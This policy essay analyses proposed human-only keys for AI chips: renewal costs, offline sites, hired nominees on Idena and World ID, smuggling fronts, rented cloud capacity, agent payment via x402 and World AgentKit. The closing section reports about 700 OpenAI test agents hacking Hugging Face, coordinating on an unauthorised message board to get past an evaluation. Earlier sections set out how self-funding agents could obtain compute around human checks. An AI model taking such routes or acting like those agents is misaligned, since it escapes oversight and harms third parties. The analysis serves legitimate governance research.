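Better hardware could help confirm who is using the key. In March 2026 the Swiss company Swissbit was preparing to preview a security key that checks its user's face and tests that the face is live, according to Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next‑gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026*. Swissbit also planned an option to check the user continuously. These checks would make a key harder to lend, but the registered person could still approve whatever someone asked them to.

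OpenAI now requires a physical key for access to its AI models with the strongest cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published in April, required stronger sign-in from 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, the company's programme for vetted security researchers. Passkeys stored in software still counted then, and organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. From 1 September, individuals must use a hardware key or fall back to default model access, as FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* reports. Yubico (2026) announced that day that the requirement had taken effect.

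This may be the closest thing in use to a human-only key for advanced AI, but it controls access to models rather than chips. It is meant to make accounts harder to steal and resell, and it applies at sign-in, so a vetted researcher can touch the key in the morning and let an agent use the account until the session ends.

### What a touch costs

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips on hourly licences, and each renewal takes one touch of a key. Someone who touches a key every two seconds can approve 1,800 renewals an hour, so the data centre needs about 5.6 people doing this at any time.

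Data entry is a reasonable guide to their pay. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) gives median earnings of $897 a week for full-time data-entry workers in the United States in 2025, or about $22.40 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that wage, the touches would cost about $125 an hour. The trading platform Ornn put the rental price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. At that price, 10,000 chips rent for $32,800 an hour, and the touches would add 0.38%.

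More generally, if $w$ is the hourly wage, $t$ the number of seconds per touch, $L$ the length of a licence in hours and $p$ the hourly rent of a chip, then

$$\text{touch cost as a share of rent} = \frac{w\,t}{3600\,L\,p}$$

The number of chips cancels out, so a larger operator pays the same share. Longer licences reduce it in proportion:

| Licence length | Touches per hour for 10,000 chips | Wages per hour | Share of chip rent |
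|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600,000 | $7,475 | 23% |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | $125 | 0.38% |
| 1 day | 417 | $5.19 | 0.016% |
| 1 week | 60 | $0.74 | 0.002% |
| 6 months | 2.3 | $0.03 | 0.00009% |

The six-month row matches the renewal period Foster suggested. With six-month renewals, one person could approve all 10,000 chips in less than a working day.

The hourly figure isn't very sensitive to rents or wages. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $2.82, which raises the share to 0.44%. If rents fell to $2, it would be 0.62%. At Ornn's price, the share would be 0.42% if holders earned the median wage for all American jobs, which is $24.51 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Doubling the data-entry wage to cover breaks, supervision and benefits gives 0.76%. The time per approval matters more. If each approval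 took ten seconds, perhaps because the holder had to type a PIN, hourly licences would add 1.9%, but daily licences would still add less than 0.1%.

A large operator can therefore pay people to touch the keys for under 1% of what its chips cost to rent, at least when approvals are quick, so an automated business that can afford the chips can also afford to hire these people. The touches would cost as much as the chips only if licences expired about every 14 seconds, and a short network fault would then stop the data centre.

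The calculation also assumes one touch per chip. Each of Petrie's blocks produces its own nonce. If each nonce needed a touch, 10,000 chips would need 100 million touches an hour and about 56,000 people. To keep to one touch per chip, the holder would have to sign for all the blocks on a chip at once. If the authoriser accepted one signature for a whole data centre, a single touch an hour would be enough, and requiring a person to be present would cost almost nothing.

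Hourly licences would burden hobbyists and small laboratories most. A server with eight H100s rents for about $26 an hour, and a person who stays beside it day and night to renew the licences costs $22.40 an hour. Most owners of one server would instead let the chips stop overnight or pay a service to approve renewals for many customers. With enough customers, such a service could bring the price of renewal back down to about 1.2 cents per chip per hour, but it would be the kind of stand-in that a human-only key is supposed to prevent.

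### Sites with no connection

Some computers are air-gapped, meaning they have no link to any outside network, because they handle classified work, trade secrets or sensitive personal data. A chip that had to contact a licence server would be useless there. The standard answer is to have the chip check a signed licence file offline, so someone can carry the file in on a storage device. Nvidia already does something similar with its virtual GPUs. Networked machines lease licences from a server, while air-gapped machines can use a file installed locally.

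That answers the objection for a licence that names only a chip and a period. Petrie's main design also needs data to leave the laboratory, because the authoriser has to sign nonces that the blocks have just generated. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that air-gapped data centres may worry about leaks. With 10,000 blocks, it would be 160 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 gigabytes for a site with 10,000 chips. The content is a bigger problem than the volume, because nonces are random numbers and well-encrypted secrets look random too, so a guard who inspected the outgoing drive couldn't tell them apart.

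A variant of the security block, which Petrie suggests because random number generators are hard to verify, could avoid this. Its nonce consists of the block's ID and a count of the licences it has used. The block records each licence by making one antifuse connection, and about 2,000 connections would be enough for five years of daily licences. Since the next nonce is predictable, an authoriser who knew the IDs could sign a year's licences in advance, and nothing would have to leave the site. But the authoriser couldn't take back licences already delivered, so the laboratory could keep running for the rest of the year.

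Signing licences in advance also weakens the human check. A year of daily licences for 10,000 chips would take 3.65 million touches, or about 2,000 hours of work at two seconds each. The signatures would show that someone was present at the signing, possibly months before the chips did the computing.

Shorter licences give more control but require regular deliveries. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that a site that loses its connection has time to use a satellite link or bring in a storage device. Where even that is impossible, a government could exempt the laboratory and inspect it in person. It would then have to make sure the exempt chips stayed there, because a chip with no lock would work for anyone who took it.

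## Hired identities and front buyers

Even if an issuer checks every applicant correctly, a handful of people can control the register by paying real people to enrol and then holding their keys. A nominee, a verified person who buys or holds a chip for somebody else, passes any test of humanity because they are human. Nobody has had the chance to take over a register of human-only chip keys this way, but it has already happened to a network that was unusually good at telling people from bots.

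### How hired people took over Idena

Idena, launched in August 2019, is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. It promised every person one account, one vote and an equal reward, whereas most blockchains pay more to those who contribute more computing power or money. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, follows the network up to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman both hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

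Every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same time and solve six puzzles in two minutes. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two different orders, only one of which told a story that a person could follow. An account reached full "human" status after four of these sessions and was terminated if its holder missed or failed several in a row. Because everyone took the test at once, one person could rarely maintain two accounts, and very rarely three. Bots failed to create fake accounts during the study period, but AI has improved so much since then that the same puzzles might not stop them today.

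Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts. The network locked 20% of everything an account earned. The holder could withdraw that money at any time, but doing so closed the account. Anyone who sold their key could take the locked money right after the sale and leave the buyer with a closed account. Buyers knew this, and they also needed a person to pass the next test, so one-off sales made little sense.

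Hiring people made more sense. By late 2020, groups of accounts were sending their rewards to the same wallet at the same time, which suggested that one person held each group's keys. Altered versions of Idena's software let people take the test without seeing their own key. In December 2020, a Russian operator told the Idena team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who took the tests for pay in local currency or found others to do it. An Indonesian operator later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts. The operator of an Egyptian pool posted a video of children taking part. It is unclear whether they were paid or thought it was a game.

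How much the participants earned is uncertain. An account's median reward was $14 per round, for 15 to 30 minutes of work, and fell as low as $1.60 when the token was cheap. The operator collected the reward and paid the participant out of it. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia and assume operators paid at least the local rate. If so, operators could have kept most of the reward.

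The Idena team first tried to warn participants with watermarks on the puzzles, which rarely worked. In March 2021 it decided to bring the pools into the open instead. Accounts could now officially delegate to a pool, which would run one node (a computer that helps maintain the ledger) for all of them and get one vote. This made pools visible, but also cheaper to run. Suppose a pool has $a$ accounts, and each earns $c$ from the tests and $m$ from maintaining the ledger. If $t$ is the cost of one person's time and $n$ the cost of a node, the pool's profit changed from

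$$P = a(c + m - t - n)$$

to

$$P = a(c + m - t) - n$$

A pool of 500 accounts now paid for one node instead of 500. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62% of the network to 27%, while accounts in pools of more than 15 rose from 22% to 61%.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. Every one showed signs that the operator held the participants' keys, such as many accounts joining or closing almost simultaneously. Transfers of money between some pools showed that they shared an owner, which left 23 separate controllers. These were less than 0.6% of the distinct entities on the network, but in May 2022 they controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest had 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

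The study calls these operators "puppeteers", which goes a little further than the evidence, since a participant might knowingly let someone else manage their account. The authors reply that delegation had removed most of the reasons to give up a key. They also argue that such a large business would have produced advertisements, complaints or lawsuits, and they found almost none, but this second argument relies on missing evidence. For a human-only key, it hardly matters whether the participants understood the deal, because either way someone other than the verified person had the key. The 40% figure may be too low, since the authors didn't examine 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts.

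### What the redesign gave up

Idena peaked at 15,778 accounts in April 2022. The pool operators were selling their tokens as soon as they got them, which pushed down the price, and by May other participants were openly discussing whether the network would collapse. The delegation rules saved it by giving each pool only one vote. Independent accounts were 27% of the total but held about 89% of the votes, which they used to change how rewards worked.

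The new rules paid people according to their stake, the amount of money locked in their accounts. In July 2022, *IIP-5* (midenaio, 2022) proposed making the reward for maintaining the ledger proportional to stake raised to the power of 0.9, so an account with 100 times the stake would earn about 63 times as much. Under the old rules, an operator who controlled 100 accounts instead of one got 100 times the reward. Splitting a fixed sum across 100 accounts would now earn only about 1.6 times as much as keeping it all in one (100/63), which is hardly enough to justify managing 100 people.

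midenaio modelled one round under both sets of rules. The direct rewards of the 38 largest pools fell by about a third, and those of people running their own node almost quadrupled. One of the three biggest networks of hired accounts died after this change, and the Indonesian pool died after later ones.

The redesign seems to have worked by no longer rewarding each person equally. Most of the gains went to those who had already locked up a lot of money, while independent participants with small stakes earned slightly less than before. A chip scheme couldn't copy this without defeating its own purpose, because a rule that favours money over personhood would also favour an AI agent that earns its own income.

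Idena also shows a risk of renewable licences. It required a live person every one to three weeks, much more often than Foster's six-month renewals would, so buyers paid people for their continuing labour instead of just buying their accounts. A chip that needed a regular touch from its registered holder would probably have the same effect.

### What a World ID has sold for

World ID, the iris-based credential, has had a black market since before its token launched. *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (The Block, May 2023) described reports that people in China, where sign-up wasn't available, were buying credentials from people in Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. The project, then called Worldcoin, acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in which someone was paid to enroll and the credential went to another person's app.

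A year later, the trade was happening openly in Singapore. According to The Straits Times' *Queues spotted in S'pore as people get their eyes scanned for cryptocurrency*, migrant workers made up most of the queue at one shopping mall, and an agent was telling them what to do. One worker said they each got about $45 in cash on average for handing over control. If he or she meant Singapore dollars, that was roughly US$33, close to the 2023 price.

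The trade may not have stopped since. In late April 2026, the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged that verified accounts were being sold on a black market (Basu, 2026, *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*). Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* noted that widespread trading would raise doubts about how well the system works in practice.

Worldcoin responded in 2023 by changing its in-person sign-up and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change. Haig's *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* describes a later pilot of Face Auth, which compares a selfie with the person who enrolled. Sellers can also take back a World ID they sold by returning to an Orb for a new scan, which gives them a new ID and disables the old one. Like Idena's locked money, this makes buying a credential risky. The project admitted in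 2023 that such precautions don't fully prevent collusion, and Idena's history suggests that buyers who need a seller's face from time to time may pay the seller to stay available.

The reset also makes it harder to limit chip purchases. Worldcoin's developer documentation, *Further Reading*, states that users can reset once every 14 days and that the new identity produces a different nullifier, the code by which a seller recognises a returning customer. A chip seller relying on nullifiers alone would therefore treat the same person as a new customer up to 26 times a year. To prevent this, the issuer would have to transfer the purchase record from the old credential to the new one, which would reduce privacy somewhat. World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, has since introduced accounts whose holders can replace their keys and recover access, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World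 ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Replacing a key without replacing the identity might solve the problem, if the nullifier stays the same.

### Front companies for banned chips

The evidence about false buyers of AI chips comes from smuggling cases. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and prosecutors have documented how buyers got around the rules. These rules concern nationality and destination, not personhood. All the alleged smugglers were human, so they could have passed a proof-of-personhood check such as an iris scan.

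The largest case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. They accuse him of masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. He has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the scheme at about 80,000 chips, but notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors also say that the sham company had far too little space to store or use what it was buying.

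In another case from March 2026, three men allegedly used a group chat called "GPU Partnership" to organise server orders. In October 2023 they ordered 750 servers for $170 million, using forged end-user certificates and fake buyers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks stopped the deal, and a second order for 500 servers also fell through. When one of the men drafted a pitch to potential partners, another allegedly told him not to mention China because it would draw the US government's attention. As of May 2026, the government had not yet decided on formal charges.

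A front company can get AI chips without a convincing reason for wanting them. Prosecutors say two men set up a fake property firm in Tampa, Florida, and used it to ship 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement disrupted two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 newer H200 chips.

Sellers do check large orders. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker whose $120 million order, on behalf of a Chinese appliance maker, was so big that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. But inspections can leave many chips unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Epoch AI treats the Megaspeed case as much less certain than the Supermicro one.

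### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved computing capacity equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimated number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because a newer chip counts as more than one H100.

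Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the public allegations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounted that total for errors and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one probably sold, and got 700,000. The first method depends heavily on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25%, guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second relies on journalists' counts, such as one newspaper's finding of nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

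Other estimates are in the same range. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, put the total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. Epoch AI reports that CNAS's central estimate was about 140,000. For the underlying paper, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's second method both build on CNAS's estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

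Trade statistics are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $30,000 a chip, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. That is too few to confirm the median, but the figure covers only one route.

Even at the low end of these ranges, people have diverted AI chips by the hundred thousand despite export licences, end-user certificates and the threat of prison. A human-only key would face the same kind of false paperwork. It would also lack one advantage of export controls, because a chip bought through a nominee doesn't have to cross a border, where customs records or a location check might expose it.

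Demand from AI agents might be weaker, however. Chinese companies have billions to spend on chips they can't buy legally, and no AI agent is known to have anywhere near that much money.

### The price of 10,000 nominees

Suppose an operator wants 10,000 chips for a cluster that no human will answer for, and each person may buy only a limited number. At $30,000 a chip, which fits the prices in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the hardware costs $300 million. If the limit is $L$ chips per person, each nominee costs $f$ and each chip costs $p$, then

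$$\text{nominee cost as a share of chip cost} = \frac{f}{L\,p}$$

The size of the cluster cancels out. The hard part is choosing $f$, since nobody has published a price for this service. Three figures give a reasonable range:

- **$30** is what a World ID cost in 2023, and would cover a nominee who enrols, hands everything over and disappears.
- **$1,820** is $14 every two weeks for five years. It assumes that nominees have to keep renewing, and that the operator pays each of them Idena's whole median reward.
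- **$15,000** is half the price of the chip. Smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so some buyers have already paid about this much extra to get around a control.

| Limit per person | Nominees needed | At $30 each | At $1,820 each | At $15,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip | 10,000 | $300,000 (0.1%) | $18.2 million (6.1%) | $150 million (50%) |
| 8 chips | 1,250 | $37,500 (0.01%) | $2.3 million (0.8%) | $18.8 million (6.3%) |
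| 100 chips | 100 | $3,000 (0.001%) | $182,000 (0.06%) | $1.5 million (0.5%) |

The percentages are shares of the $300 million. Only the premium in the top right corner looks like a serious deterrent, and smugglers' customers have paid that much. A limit of eight would be more practical than a limit of one, because AI servers commonly hold eight chips, but it would cut the cost of nominees by a factor of eight. With a limit of 100, the payments hardly matter at any of these prices.

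The price of a chip nominee is probably well above $30. The people who sold their World IDs gave up something they had little use for, while a chip nominee would put their name to a $30,000 purchase and might have to explain it to the police. Chip sellers might also notice if someone on a low wage bought an AI chip. And many of the cheapest nominees live in countries where Nvidia can't freely sell its best chips. Idena's largest pool operator, for example, was Russian.

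Managing the nominees could easily cost more than paying them. If it took ten hours to find, instruct and supervise each one, at the $22.40 an hour that American data-entry workers earn, 10,000 nominees would cost $2.2 million in staff time, more than seven times the $300,000 needed to pay them $30 each. A limit of one chip per person would require all 10,000 nominees, more than three times the number of accounts that Idena's three largest controllers had between them in May 2022 (about 3,000). A limit of eight would require 1,250 people, fewer than the Indonesian operator had alone.

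Theft would be another expense for the operator. On paper, the nominee owns the chip, and an operator who has broken the law can't sue to get it back. A nominee who received $30 could make a thousand times as much by selling the chip. Idena's operators had this problem on a small scale. One complained of a stolen balance when a participant had apparently got hold of their own key and taken the money. If 1% of the nominees kept their chips, the operator would lose $3 million. A regulator could make such theft more likely by letting registered holders reclaim a chip at any time, much as Idena let people withdraw their locked money.

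The operator would also have to transfer $300 million to people who couldn't otherwise afford the chips, and payments from one source to thousands of buyers leave a pattern in bank records. Ohlhaver and colleagues found Idena's pools by looking for the reverse pattern, in which money flows from many accounts to one wallet. Any nominee might also inform on the operator, and this risk grows with the number of nominees.

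Staff time and theft together add about $5.2 million under a limit of one chip per person, or less than 2% of the price of the chips. So the extra cost alone won't stop anyone who can afford the cluster. Having to keep thousands of people quiet might stop them, but only if the limit is very low and the cluster is large. A self-funding AI agent that wants ten chips needs at most ten nominees, and only two if the limit is eight.

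A strict limit would also block every legitimate company that needs 10,000 chips, so a workable scheme would have to let companies register many chips under a few named people. An operator could then set up a company instead of using nominees, as the two men in Tampa allegedly did.

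## Companies, rented capacity and delegated agents

An operator can sometimes get around a human-only key without using a false buyer. Companies already own most AI chips, and because a company can't pass an iris scan, a human-only rule has to name a person to stand in for it.

### One officer, 100,000 chips

Banks have the same problem when a company opens an account. In their know-your-customer checks, they look for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. They trace shareholdings up to individual people, and commonly look for anyone with at least 25%. Someone who owns 60% of a parent company that owns half of the account holder would count, because their indirect stake is 30% (0.6 × 0.5).

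A large listed company may have no shareholder that big. The check then applies to a responsible officer, a named manager with authority over the company. For chips, an officer is the better choice anyway, because a shareholder may never have seen the data centre and probably can't switch anything off.

US export controls on advanced chips already depend partly on where the buyer is headquartered. Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that its licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate. A company with American headquarters would pass that test even if software made all its decisions.

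A company with 100,000 chips wouldn't get more supervision by naming more than one officer to answer for them. Spending even one minute a year on each chip would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a full working year. With a limit of 100 chips per officer, the company would need 1,000 officers, none of whom could stop a large training run alone and each of whom could blame the others. One person with the power to shut everything down is easier to hold responsible. If each of the five companies that own 71% of the world's AI compute named one officer, each officer would answer for the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s on average.

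If a company can qualify through one officer, the key no longer limits how many chips an operator can run. Under a limit of eight chips per person, the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster would need 1,250 paid nominees, but only one officer if it set up a company. At $200,000 a year for five years, that officer would cost $1 million, or 0.3% of the chips' $300 million price. A regulator could require officers to hold the renewal key themselves and face personal penalties. That would deter some people, but an officer who does whatever an AI agent tells them would still appear to comply.

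### Renting from a lawful owner

When a customer rents a chip, the chip stays in its rack and the verified owner keeps the key. The owner can honestly renew every licence while the customer does all the computing remotely. None of the hardware locks would stop this, because the chip never changes hands.

Renting also removes the need for capital, because an AI agent can start with enough money for the first hour. At September's price of $3.28 an hour, renting an H100 for a year costs about $28,700, nearly as much as buying one for $30,000.

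An agent may not need to rent a chip to use one. Cloud companies sell infrastructure (a bare machine), platforms (a managed service for building or training software) and finished software such as a chatbot. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief on a pending US bill, warns that a rule limited to infrastructure would miss customers who train models on a managed platform. The gap is wider for agents, because an agent that buys a model's answers one request at a time uses someone else's chips without renting a machine.

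Cloud providers have much more control than chip sellers. Heim and Egan (2023) compared the two for the Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. A seller of ordinary chips can't see who uses them later or control how they are used, though hardware controls might eventually allow this. A cloud provider already measures each customer's usage in order to bill for it. It can also check a customer's identity repeatedly and cut the customer off at any time.

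A human-only rule would be easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones, and wouldn't need new circuits. A provider could ask for a personhood credential when a customer opens an account, and again every few weeks. The provider would still find it hard to tell whether the customer is directing the work, since billing data mostly record how much computing the customer uses.

Heim and Egan were concerned instead with large training runs by foreign rivals. They wanted know-your-customer checks only for customers above a high threshold, and supported the figure of $10^{26}$ operations from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H100s would take 90 days to reach the threshold, while a self-funding agent with ten would take almost 800 years.

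Heim and Egan suggested that providers report smaller customers' total usage by region every six months. These reports could reveal a company splitting a big job among several providers to stay under the threshold, but a few hundred small agents would barely change a regional total. Catching them would require a threshold close to zero, so a student renting one chip for an afternoon would face the same check as a large laboratory.

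Heim and Egan proposed that providers compare customers near the threshold using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Providers would need something similar to enforce a limit per person. Heim and Egan also warned that customers may move to countries with weaker rules if one country acts alone.

### What American rules require of providers

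For most of the cloud industry's history, American export controls did not cover rented computing. BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a chip could therefore rent one abroad.

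BIS narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

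"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as one count together. The rule also covers chips bought for another purpose and later rented to such customers. A provider near the threshold has to find out where its large customers and their parent companies are based, but not whether a person there is directing the work. An agent with ten H100s would be at about 1.3% of the threshold.

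The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports researchers' estimate that these data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. Most of that share goes to ByteDance, which they expected to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US providers by the end of 2026, though their range ran from 10,000 to 200,000. Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them.

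He seems to be right about the scale. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Customers who can rent legally have much less reason to hire nominees or invent a property firm.

One rule in the Federal Register directly requires cloud customer checks. It sets conditions for licences to export certain chips to China, and it requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Those procedures are meant to exclude users whom US export rules prohibit, and the rules don't prohibit a user merely for being an AI agent.

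Congress may go further and give BIS explicit authority to control remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would leave BIS to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover. The Senate had not voted on it as of 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Senate text covers only infrastructure, while IAPS reads the House text as broad enough to include finished software, and therefore access to AI models.

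A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). All of these measures are about nationality. A government could use much of the same system to have providers check for a responsible human, but it would have to cover far smaller customers.

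### Paying without a person

A cloud account normally requires a credit card or a contract, and getting either usually involves a person. The x402 payment protocol removes that step. Web servers can answer a request with a numbered code, such as 404 for a missing page, and code 402 has long been reserved for "payment required". The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published a way to use it in May 2025. Coinbase's *How x402 works* divides a payment into nine steps, which come down to these:

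1. An agent requests something from a server, such as a web search.
2. The server replies that it requires payment and states the price, the recipient and the ways to pay.
3. The agent's digital wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a separate payment service, to verify the payment.
5. The server does the work, has the facilitator settle the payment, and returns the result.

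The exchange takes seconds. According to Base's *x402 payments*, any agent with money in its wallet can pay without human approval or an existing account. Someone may have funded the wallet, but the protocol works the same way if the agent earned the money.

The sums are still small. By April 2026, Coinbase had counted 69,000 active agents and 165 million x402 transactions worth about $50 million in total, according to Spark's *x402*. The average payment was about 30 cents. At September's rental price, $50 million would rent about 1,700 H100s for a year, and the world has the equivalent of perhaps 16 million.

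Agents can already rent computing capacity and pay for it automatically, as services from io.net and Conway Cloud show. Browserbase uses x402 to rent out web browsers that run on its machines. This isn't the same as renting out AI chips, but a chip owner could sell time in the same way.

### A human credential for a machine

On 17 March 2026, World launched AgentKit, which lets a person with a World ID delegate it to AI agents. The credential that was supposed to separate humans from machines now vouches for machines, or, as Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, put it, helps bots "borrow a person's humanity". AgentKit works alongside x402, and Exa's *World AgentKit* explains how the two fit together on a search service:

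1. The person verifies through World's app and registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain. This happens once, and the same person can register many agents.
2. When the agent asks for a search, the server sends a price and also a challenge containing a random number.
3. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's private key.
4. The server checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous code for the human behind it.
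5. The server checks how much of the free allowance that human has used. If some is left, the agent gets its results without paying.

A workable human-only rule has to allow software to act for people, and AgentKit gives a server some evidence that a person chose to back the agent. But that evidence can be old, because the person approves the registration and the agent then signs alone. Browserbase states that any agent signing with the registered wallet's private key can prove human backing. Neither company describes a later check that the person is still alive or still knows what the agent is doing.

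A human-only key is supposed to stay with its holder, but AgentKit is designed without that requirement. Like other personhood credentials, it also doesn't identify anyone who could be sued.

Both services also treat the proof as optional. An agent that has it gets a discount or a better product, but an agent without it can still pay for access. Exa accepts payment in USDC, a digital dollar, from agents with no registered human. Browserbase never refuses a paid request over a missing proof, but it gives these agents a standard browser instead of one that websites' bot protection recognises.

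### Testing the limit per human

AgentKit's designers say payment can't allocate scarce things fairly. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, one of them gives the example of ticket sales, where agents with enough money could buy every ticket. A limit per human would prevent this, because using more agents wouldn't get anyone more tickets. Snow adds that just knowing a thousand agents belong to one person is useful. When the social network Moltbook opened to AI agents, 1.6 million registered within days, and nobody could reliably say how many people were behind them.

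The argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose each service allows each human $q$ units of some resource, an operator controls the credentials of $h$ humans, and there are $S$ services that count separately. The most the operator can get is

$$U = h\,q\,S$$

The allowance doesn't depend on the number of agents. If an agent copies itself and its wallet key a thousand times, all the copies share one allowance. This is a serious obstacle for a self-replicating agent, since each new copy leaves less for the others.

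But the formula only holds if the limit is strict, and Exa's limit only protects its free trial. Each human gets 100 free requests a month across all their agents, and can pay for more. If 1,000 agents with the same owner each made 1,000 searches a month, the owner would get 100 searches free and pay for the other 999,900. If Exa refused payment beyond the allowance, the owner would need 10,000 human credentials for the same searches.

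An operator could also raise $h$ by hiring people, as Idena's pool operators did. Using more services raises $S$ unless those services pool their counts, and Exa counts even its own searches and page contents separately.

A strict limit on chips would also limit computing power rather than the number of agents. If one chip can serve 50 agents at once, a person allowed eight chips could run 400. That may be acceptable if the worry is an agent that grows without bound, but a few hundred agents could still do damage.

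AgentKit can't be more reliable than the identity check it depends on. In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers argues that even the strongest framework for checking agents fails without strong checks on the people or companies they represent. Ayers runs an identity-checking company, so he has an interest in making this argument, but the black market in World IDs supports it.

### When the agents are already inside

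In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents didn't have to buy or rent chips, because they were already running on compute that OpenAI had lawfully provided.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July. They described a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The public had previously thought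 that one or two agents were responsible. The agents were trying to find a way past a common hacking evaluation.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a prototype research model that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI investigated why its safeguards had failed and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. METR had to rely on OpenAI for access, but stated that every redaction important to its conclusions was marked in the report.

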